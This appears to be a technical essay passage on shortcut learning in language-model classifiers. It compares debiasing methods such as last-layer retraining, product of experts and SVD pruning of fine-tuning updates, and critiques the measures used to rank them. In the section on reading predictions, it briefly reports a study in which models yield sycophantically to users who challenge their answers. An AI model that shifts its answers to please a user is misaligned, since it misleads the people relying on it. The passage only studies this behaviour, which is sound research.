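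The result also can't show that the model uses such words properly. Haraguchi and colleagues counted "Excellent" as a shortcut because their model seemed to ignore complaints elsewhere in the review. Removing "excellent" from a review that really is positive wouldn't reveal this fault. The screen might reveal it, and the eight IMDB patterns passed the screen, according to the paper's appendix. BERT apparently favoured the linked label more often when the words were present and that label was wrong. The two tests give different results because a word can be replaceable and still have too much influence in the wrong context.

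There is another reason to expect small shifts, which has to do with probabilities close to 1. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, show that under a common model of how shortcuts arise, a shortcut adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of a label:

log-odds with the shortcut = log-odds from the real evidence + λ

λ = ln(share of examples with the label that have the shortcut / share of other examples that have it)

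The log-odds are the logarithm of p / (1 − p), so adding a fixed amount to them multiplies the odds by a fixed number. If removing a pattern divides the odds by four, a probability of 0.80 falls 30 points to 0.50, but a probability of 0.99 falls only to 0.96, a drop just short of the 3-point threshold. IMDB reviews are long and usually contain plenty of evidence, so BERT's probabilities may well be close to 1. The same dependence on a pattern could therefore reach the threshold in MNLI but not in IMDB.

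CivilComments gives a different reason to doubt the control. Its derogatory words, such as "idiot" and "stupid", produced the largest shift of all, −66.8 points for BERT. These words are evidence of toxicity much as "superb" is evidence of praise, yet only the derogatory words count as a shortcut. GPT-4o can easily replace praise with other praise, but removing the insults from a comment may make it less toxic. The audit checked only five rewrites for this pattern.

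The shifts for patterns involving race, religion or sexual orientation were also large, between −43.0 and −52.1 points. They too are hard to interpret, since hate speech needs a target. A better test of these patterns would add group names to harmless comments, as HateCheck does.

### Two ways to use the patterns for debiasing

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) introduced last-layer retraining in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They found that a network that seems to depend on a shortcut has often learned the real task as well. In one experiment, they trained a classifier on bird photographs in which the background matched the type of bird 95% of the time. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on ordinary test images but 93.7% when the birds appeared on plain grey. The network could recognise the birds, but its last layer gave the background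 too much weight, so retraining only that layer can be enough.

Building the balanced data for the new layer normally requires people to label the groups, but Ravuru and Srivastava use their patterns instead. For each confirmed pattern, they sort the training examples by label and by whether the pattern is present, take equal numbers from each group, and pool the selected examples.

In product of experts, the limited model's only input is which patterns are present. Suppose these patterns lead it to assign a probability of 0.80 to contradiction and 0.10 to each of the other two labels. If the main model has learned nothing and assigns each label a probability of one third, the combined probability of contradiction is 0.80. When contradiction is the correct label, the classification loss is only 0.22, so training gives the main model little incentive to learn the pattern. When the correct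 label is entailment, the loss is 2.30, which pushes the main model strongly toward using other evidence. Users get only the main model.

The method can overcorrect. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, added an artificial word to MNLI hypotheses that usually indicated the label, along with a second word that showed when the first was unreliable. The main model learned to treat the first word as evidence against the label it suggested, giving that label an average probability of 22.5% on test examples where the second word marked the first as unreliable. A model that ignored the first word would have given it about 33%.

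### The rankings disagree

The table compares methods on BERT, averaged over three seeds. "Cut in shift" is how much the average shift shrank for the confirmed patterns, regardless of direction. The paper doesn't say which task this column covers, but it is probably MNLI, which would mean nine patterns. For worst-group accuracy, the MNLI groups combine the label with the presence of a negation word, and the CivilComments groups combine it with a mention of one of eight identities, such as Muslim or female. The CivilComments results use nine patterns.

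| Method | Cut in shift | MNLI, worst group | HANS | CivilComments, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | 62.1% | 52.4% | 59.0% |
| Last-layer retraining | 62.3% | 37.9% | No gain | 71.8% |
| Retraining the whole network on the same groups | 61.9% | 68.6% | 56.8% | 67.0% |
| Product of experts | 51.7% | 71.3% | 63.8% | 66.0% |
| Erasing the patterns (LEACE) | Not measured | 35.2% | 57.3% | 65.4% |

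Last-layer retraining cut the shift the most, but it lowered ordinary MNLI accuracy by 3.4 points and made results on MNLI's worst group much worse. It also did not help on HANS, although the paper gives no HANS score for this version, only 51.3% for a variant with a different penalty on large weights. Product of experts cut the shift less but gained 11.4 points on HANS. On CivilComments, last-layer retraining was 5.9 points ahead.

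The gap between 62.3% and 51.7% is too uncertain to rank the two methods. The standard deviation for product of experts was 22.8 points over only three seeds, compared with 6.3 for last-layer retraining. The measure also ignores direction, so it doesn't distinguish a model that still relies on a pattern from one that has overcorrected. A shift that went from −10 to +4 would count as a 60% reduction, the same as one from −10 to −4.

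A smaller shift may mean only that the model is less confident, not that it relies less on the pattern. Suppose retraining does nothing except divide all of a model's log-odds by four. With two labels, probabilities of 0.90 and 0.75 become about 0.63 and 0.57. The shift falls 56%, from 15 points to less than 7, but no predicted label changes. The paper doesn't report how confident the retrained models were, so this explanation remains possible. Counting how often a rewrite changes the predicted label would be a useful check.

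### How much the HANS gain shows

Product of experts improved accuracy unevenly across the three parts of HANS, each of which tests one overlap rule. On non-entailment pairs, accuracy rose from 9.5% to 54.3% for hypotheses that reuse the premise's words in any order, from 1.4% to 15.3% for unbroken runs of its words, and from 5.3% to 29.0% for complete grammatical units. The debiased model still got most of these pairs wrong in the last two parts.

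The 54.3% is an average of 37.4%, 50.9% and 74.7% for the three seeds. Such variation is normal on HANS. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MNLI 100 times. Accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%, but accuracy on HANS pairs that swap subject and object ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. Three seeds suggest that product of experts helps, but are too few to measure how much. *Mind the Trade-off* (2020) reports 69.2% on HANS, averaged over five runs, with a limited model designed by hand around word overlap, so specifying the shortcut by hand may still work better. However, the paper used its own training settings, which could account for some of the difference.

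In the paper's appendix, the researchers also ran product of experts with the ten single words most strongly linked to the labels, and the HANS score was 60.5%. A list of single words cannot represent overlap between two sentences, yet it produced about 8 points of the 11-point gain. The run used only one seed, but it suggests that much of the improvement did not come from targeting the overlap patterns that the rewrites had confirmed.

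### Why last-layer retraining failed on one task and won on the other

Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that the MNLI shortcuts are too spread out across the three labels to be corrected by retraining the last layer. But Kirichenko and colleagues used the same technique with BERT on MNLI, with groups defined by negation, and raised worst-group accuracy from 65.9% to 74.7%. They retrained the layer on data the network had not seen, and still reached 71.5% when they reused the training data, as UNMASK does. The fall to 37.9% may therefore have more to do with how UNMASK builds its balanced sample, which pools groups for nine overlapping patterns.

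On CivilComments, reusing the training data made a much bigger difference for Kirichenko and colleagues, who reached 70.1% with new data and 58.0% without it. Such training details can evidently matter as much as the choice of method. UNMASK reused the training data and reached 71.8%, so the claim that it matches the method with human-labelled groups holds for the scores but not the procedure.

It is also unclear whether the CivilComments score measures reliance on the shortcut. The ordinary model did worst on toxic comments that mention Christians, where treating a group's name as toxic would give the right answer. Only about 11% of the training comments are toxic, but last-layer retraining uses equal numbers of toxic and harmless ones, so the new layer probably flags more comments of every kind. That alone could raise the worst-group score by catching toxic comments the ordinary model missed.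 A control that balanced the labels but ignored the patterns would show how much of the gain comes from label balancing.

The results for product of experts support the same doubt. Its worst-group accuracy was 69.3% with the list of single words, which contained only insults and no group names, and 66.0% with UNMASK's patterns. Yet for each of the eight identities, the version using UNMASK's patterns was more accurate on harmless comments and less accurate on toxic ones. If the aim is to stop a model from treating identities as toxic, UNMASK's patterns worked better despite the lower worst-group accuracy.

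### What the system leaves out

The search finds only patterns that someone could write as a line of code. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that this excludes topic, style and other features that depend on meaning. The search can also miss simple patterns. On CivilComments, it recovered six of the eight labelled identities but missed "male" and "female". A debiasing method could therefore score well on every pattern found and still leave the model relying on a shortcut the search missed.

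Rewrites are also a poor test of methods that use rewrites. Matton and colleagues reduce shortcut reliance without training. They ask a language model for versions of the input with different values of the shortcut, such as a biography with the gender changed, and average the predictions. Rewriting the original biography in the same way would barely change that average, so the shift would be close to zero by design. Masking tests of DBR are circular in the same way.

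UNMASK's own screen could provide a fairer comparison. After debiasing, a researcher could calculate r(present) − r(absent) for every model on the same unseen examples. This would measure how often the pattern still leads each model to the wrong label, without masks or rewrites. Pairs with negation may be harder than pairs without it, but that difficulty would be the same for all models. Ravuru and Srivastava use the two rates only to decide which patterns to rewrite, and do not report them for any debiased model.

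## Testing cues in fine-tuned large language models

Most debiasing comparisons so far have used BERT or RoBERTa, which have a mask token and, once trained for a task, a fixed output for each label. Generative language models usually have neither and instead generate text from a prompt, so researchers have to decide what should replace the hidden words and what counts as the same prediction.

### Hiding words in a prompt

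A prompt contains instructions as well as the text to classify. If a researcher hid everything except "not", the model would have no indication that the task was to compare two sentences. The researcher must therefore keep the instructions and any answer options. Only the text being classified then counts as context, and the "empty" input for a normalised score is the whole prompt without that text. Given this input, a chat model might sensibly ask for the missing sentences instead of giving a label.

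If a model has no mask token, researchers can delete words, switch off attention to them or replace them. Kamp and colleagues replaced words with a random vector in two small generative models and got sufficiency scores similar to those from deletion. However, they had fine-tuned both models for the task, which may matter a great deal. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, compared a fine-tuned version of Gemma-2b with its developers' instruction-tuned version. They replaced 10% to 50% of the words in short film-review sentences, using three ways of choosing which words to replace. They counted an altered sentence as out of distribution if the model gave it a lower probability than it gave 99% of the originals.

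| Replacement | Out of distribution, fine-tuned model | Out of distribution, instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.3% to 2.3% | 19.9% to 81.4% |
| Attention switched off | 0% to 0.1% | 62.6% to 80.9% |
| Mask token | 0% to 0.5% | 93.3% to 98.5% |
| New words from an editing model | 0.4% to 2.0% | 1.3% to 10.9% |

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh take the low figures to mean that fine-tuned models cope well with altered text. But they also cite research showing that fine-tuning makes a model worse at detecting unusual text, so the figures may only mean that this detector stopped working. The results for the instruction-tuned model are a clear warning, and a sufficiency test would usually hide far more than half of the words.

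Their editing model can't serve as is as the filler in a sufficiency test, because they trained it to write text with a chosen label and used it to flip predictions. But a researcher could keep "not", have the editing model write a context in which the premise entails the hypothesis, and see whether the model under test still predicts contradiction. Someone would have to check the new labels.

### Reading the prediction

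If the prompt asks for a choice between A and B, the researcher can compare the probabilities of those two tokens and use the formulas from earlier sections. Free-text responses are harder to score. *JoPA* (2024), which masks parts of a prompt to explain a response, measures both how likely the model is to repeat its original response and how much its new response differs. The first measure can be low even when the model gives the same answer in other words, and the second depends on the method used to compare the two responses.

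Forcing a choice avoids both problems, but the answer format can affect the result. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested how eleven leading models react when a user challenges their answer. The models' ranking when the user asserted the opposite answer was almost unrelated to their ranking when the user only questioned the original answer. The two rankings were more similar when the models had to answer yes or no, but the models also drifted towards "no" under pressure.

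Hiding the context is therefore the least reliable of the three kinds of test for a model used as released. Putting the phrase into other real text or inserting it where it was absent still works, because the model receives an ordinary prompt either way. Matton and colleagues tested inserted phrases on six models that they had not fine-tuned. The models judged solutions to maths problems, each followed by an opinion such as "I think this solution is correct". The researchers arranged the opinions so that they tended to be wrong. The models then rated a correct solution above an incorrect one only 11% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Averaging each model's predictions over all the possible opinions raised this to 61%.

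### Removing a demographic cue

In *BELIEFSIM*, Borah, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained language models to predict whether a particular person would believe a news claim. The model receives the claim, a demographic fact about the person, such as their gender or education, and up to two of the person's earlier judgments. The demographic fact is a possible shortcut because a model could predict that less educated people believe every claim, regardless of its content.

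The paper compares two ways of training. Head tuning keeps the language model fixed and trains only two small output layers, one on survey answers typical of each group and the other on people's judgments of claims. The results table labels the second method "full fine-tuning", but the rest of the paper describes LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the model's weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

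The paper tests reliance by removing or altering a shortcut feature and measuring the flip rate and the probability change. The flip rate is the share of examples whose predicted label changes. The probability change is the average absolute change, in percentage points, in the probability of the class the model originally predicted. The paper doesn't identify the feature used in this test, but the feature is presumably the demographic fact. The training data came from PANDORA and MIST-1, and MIST-2 has new participants.

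| Training | Model | Flip rate, PANDORA and MIST-1 | Probability change | Flip rate, MIST-2 | Probability change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Llama | 2.39% | 1.48 | 0% | 0 |
| LoRA | Qwen | 1.73% | 4.76 | 10.98% | 7.00 |
| LoRA | Mistral | 3.23% | 0.24 | 0% | 1.29 |
| Head tuning | Llama | 0% | 1.25 | 0% | 1.29 |
| Head tuning | Qwen | 0.80% | 2.61 | 0% | 4.27 |
| Head tuning | Mistral | 0% | 0.71 | 0% | 0.69 |

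Borah and colleagues conclude that head tuning reduces reliance on shortcuts. The flip rates support this, but the only large difference is for Qwen on MIST-2. The probability changes favor head tuning less consistently, with head tuning showing the smaller change in four of six comparisons.

The two measures give different results because whether a label flips depends on how close the prediction was to 50%. Mistral with LoRA changed 3.23% of its labels, although its probabilities moved by only 0.24 points on average. Head-tuned Llama's probabilities moved five times as far, but none of its labels changed. A training method could therefore lower the flip rate just by making the model more confident.

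Qwen's answers flipped in 10.98% of cases when the feature was missing or altered, and its accuracy fell by 10.27 points. With two labels, every flip makes a correct answer wrong or a wrong answer correct, so about 97% of the flips must have made correct answers wrong. The feature therefore improved accuracy, at least on this dataset. That is not surprising when the task is to simulate people from different groups, and Borah and colleagues warn that a flip need not mean stereotyping. However, head-tuned Qwen was more accurate on MIST-2 than the LoRA version (92.4% compared with 89.3%), so it evidently did not need to rely on the feature as much.

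All of this concerns necessity. To test sufficiency, one would keep the demographic fact, change the claim and the earlier judgments, and check whether the prediction stays the same more often than people's real judgments do.

An earlier experiment in the same paper, run before any fine-tuning, has a better control. The researchers selected claims that the compared demographic groups believed equally often, so a person's group gave no information about whether they believed the claim. They then changed the group in the prompt. Changing the person's education flipped 33.3% of Llama-3-8B's predictions and none of Mistral's. The education test seems to have had only 36 cases, so 33.3% would be 12 predictions.

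A model's generated explanation can mention a cue that had no effect on its prediction. In all 36 education cases, Mistral's written answer mentioned the person's education, and one answer explained that someone who had completed their education was less likely to believe such a sensational claim. Yet swapping the education never changed the prediction.

### How many flips are noise?

Borah and colleagues don't report how often an irrelevant edit changes a label. Basu and Chakraborty (2026) estimated this in *When Names Change Verdicts* for eleven language models making decisions about loans, hiring and similar matters. Changing only punctuation or swapping one word for a synonym flipped about 5% of decisions. Swapping names and other demographic details flipped 2.2%, while changing the prestige of a source flipped 5.8% overall and 22.6% in finance.

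Each model needs its own noise level. Claude Opus 4.6 changed its decision in just 1.3% of tests, so its noise level can't be 5%. Basu and Chakraborty also sensibly compare each swap with 20 random word substitutions in the same part of the text. But their formula requires that, in more than 55% of cases, the swap flips the decision more often than the random edits do. That share can't exceed the swap's flip rate, so even the 22.6% in finance would fail. Subtracting the random edits' flip rate from the swap's would be simpler and would work.

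### Feature strength: two cues that always coincide

Removing a cue measures how much a trained model depends on it. Another set of experiments from 2026 tested which of two cues a model learns when both predict the training labels equally well. For example, if every training passage is either Spanish code, labelled X, or English prose, labelled Y, a classifier can reach perfect accuracy on them by detecting either the language or the presence of code. The test uses Spanish prose and English code, for which the two cues predict different labels.

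In each of these held-out groups, the researchers measured the log-odds of the label that fits the language over the label that fits the code, and averaged the two:

difference(language, code) = ½ × (log-odds on Spanish prose + log-odds on English code)

In an invented example, the classifier gives the label that fits the language a probability of 0.95 on Spanish prose and 0.80 on English code. The log-odds are 2.94 and 1.39, and their average is about 2.2. A positive average means that the classifier follows the language.

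Averaging over both groups cancels out any general preference for one label, because a classifier that favours X appears to follow the language on Spanish prose and the code on English code.

The researchers ran such contests for 663 pairs drawn from 37 features, mostly with the small model Qwen3-1.7B. They found that each feature could have a single number, its strength, such that

difference(A, B) ≈ strength(A) − strength(B)

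Each feature can be given a strength, much as the Elo system rates chess players. Strengths estimated from the other pairs of features predicted the winner of a held-out pair 92.4% of the time for fine-tuned models and 96.5% of the time for linear probes of a fixed model's internal activations. Fine-tuning and probing often favoured different features, with a rank correlation of 0.63.

The language of a passage and leetspeak (such as writing "3" for "e") were among the strongest features, while lying, sycophancy and harmful advice were among the weakest. In one test, a fine-tuned classifier that could have learned either emotional tone or lying classified by tone, even for a passage in which every sentence was false. Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually made fine-tuned models rely more on it but hardly affected probes.

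Strength differs from sufficiency because it compares two cues that conflict. Lying might be sufficient for a prediction when the tone is neutral, yet the classifier might still follow tone when the two conflict. Each comparison requires training a new classifier, so the strength score describes a way of training rather than a finished model. An auditor couldn't use it on a model already in service, but a developer could use it to check whether a debiasing method makes the classifier follow the intended feature more often. Data balancing would need a few examples from the held-out groups, because two of the four combinations of cues otherwise have no training examples.

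A difference near zero may mean that the model uses both cues, or that it gives nearly every input the same label. The second outcome occurred in around 40% of fine-tuning runs when two features were about equally strong, and the averaging that cancels a preference for one label hides it. The results are preliminary. AI tools ran most of the experiments, nobody reviewed the code in detail, and according to the write-up, at least one conclusion is more likely than not to be wrong.

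### Removing part of the fine-tuning update

Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, propose to debias a model after fine-tuning, without training it again. For each weight matrix, they subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones. Singular value decomposition then splits this update into a sum of simple patterns, ordered from largest to smallest:

W(fine-tuned) − W(original) = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

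Here each pair of u and v is two lists of numbers that together define a pattern, and σ is the pattern's size. They keep the largest patterns, drop the rest and add the result back to the original weights. They hypothesize that the task is encoded mostly in the large patterns and shortcuts in the small ones.

Sun and Troitskii measured reliance by the gap in accuracy between groups of examples where the shortcut helps and groups where it misleads. Across three models and four datasets, including MNLI and CivilComments, dropping the small patterns cut this gap by 23% to 68% and lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. In the abstract, they claim a reduction of up to five times, but 68% is only about three times. They also say that the method needs no group labels, but they chose how much to keep by looking for the largest cut in the gap, and calculating the gap requires those labels.

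In their most instructive test, they plant a shortcut, as in the validation experiments described earlier. They put a fixed marker at the start of every negative IMDB review in the training data and of no positive ones. In the test data, half of the negative reviews and half of the positive reviews have the marker.

| Model | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.88 | about 0 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.51 | 0.83 |
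| After keeping 5% of the patterns | 0.87 | 0.04 |

The groups are equal in size, so the second row implies about 93% accuracy where the marker helps and 10% where it misleads, which means the model had nearly stopped using the review.

The marker and the sentiment of the reviews both predicted the training labels, so the marker was not quite the only signal that fine-tuning could learn, although Sun and Troitskii describe it that way. Their experiment is another test of which of two coinciding cues a model learns, and the model relied much more on the marker.

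The recovery in the last row is so large because the model has returned almost to its state before fine-tuning. Sun and Troitskii acknowledge this and present the test as the limiting case, in which the update contains nothing worth keeping. They also concede that they can't tell how much of the improvement on the four ordinary datasets has the same cause. In their controls, keeping the smallest patterns or a random selection worked less well than keeping the largest. A more direct control would multiply the whole update by, say, one half. If that closed the gap as much for the same loss of accuracy, there would be no reason to think that shortcuts are in the small patterns.

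The gap also combines two kinds of error that are easy to separate in the test data, and a debiasing method might fix one but not the other. Positive reviews with the marker show whether the marker is sufficient for a negative prediction, while negative reviews without it show whether its absence is sufficient for a positive one.

### Comparing debiasing methods across models

Each of these measures could rank debiasing methods, but they need different kinds of access and leave different things uncontrolled.

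| Measure | What it needs | What it leaves uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | Predicted labels only | Random flips, and how many predictions were near 50% |
| Change in log-odds | Token probabilities | The model's general level of confidence |
| Feature strength | The ability to train the model | Whether the result holds when the cues only partly coincide |
| Gap between groups | Labelled examples of each group | General ability, and how hard each group is |

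Flip rate and the gap between groups can both be measured on a commercial model that returns only text, and flip rate doesn't need labelled examples. *FiLoRA* (2026) uses the opposite of flip rate, how often predictions stay the same when a shortcut feature is removed, to compare its own method with full fine-tuning, LoRA and prompting. A model that gave every input the same label would score perfectly on either measure, so accuracy needs to be reported too. Huang and Zhang found that flip effects grew several-fold near a model's decision boundary, which makes it risky to compare models whose confidence differs.

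The change in log-odds handles this better because, in the model of shortcuts that Matton and colleagues use, it is the same for confident and uncertain predictions. But like UNMASK's shift, it would still shrink if a debiasing method scaled down all of a model's log-odds.

One way to avoid the confidence problem is to score only how well a model ranks the examples when the cue points the wrong way, as in the maths test above, because rescaling a model's confidence doesn't change the ranking. Matton and colleagues did this for six models, each fine-tuned on data in which the user's opinion strongly predicted the label. They compared retraining on balanced data with Select-CTTA, their method of averaging predictions over edited versions of the input. The table shows how often a model rated a correct solution above an incorrect one, averaged over the six models.

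| Method | Fine-tuned on the whole text | Fine-tuned on the label only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 8% |
| Balanced training data | 69% | 79% |
| Averaging over edits | 73% | 68% |

Averaging does better in the first column and balanced data does better in the second, although both columns use the same task, models and planted opinions. On a second task, telling attorneys from paralegals with gender as the shortcut, the two methods were within a point of each other in both settings. The better method for the maths task depended on whether fine-tuning also trained the model to predict the words of the problem. A comparison of debiasing methods could easily omit this detail.
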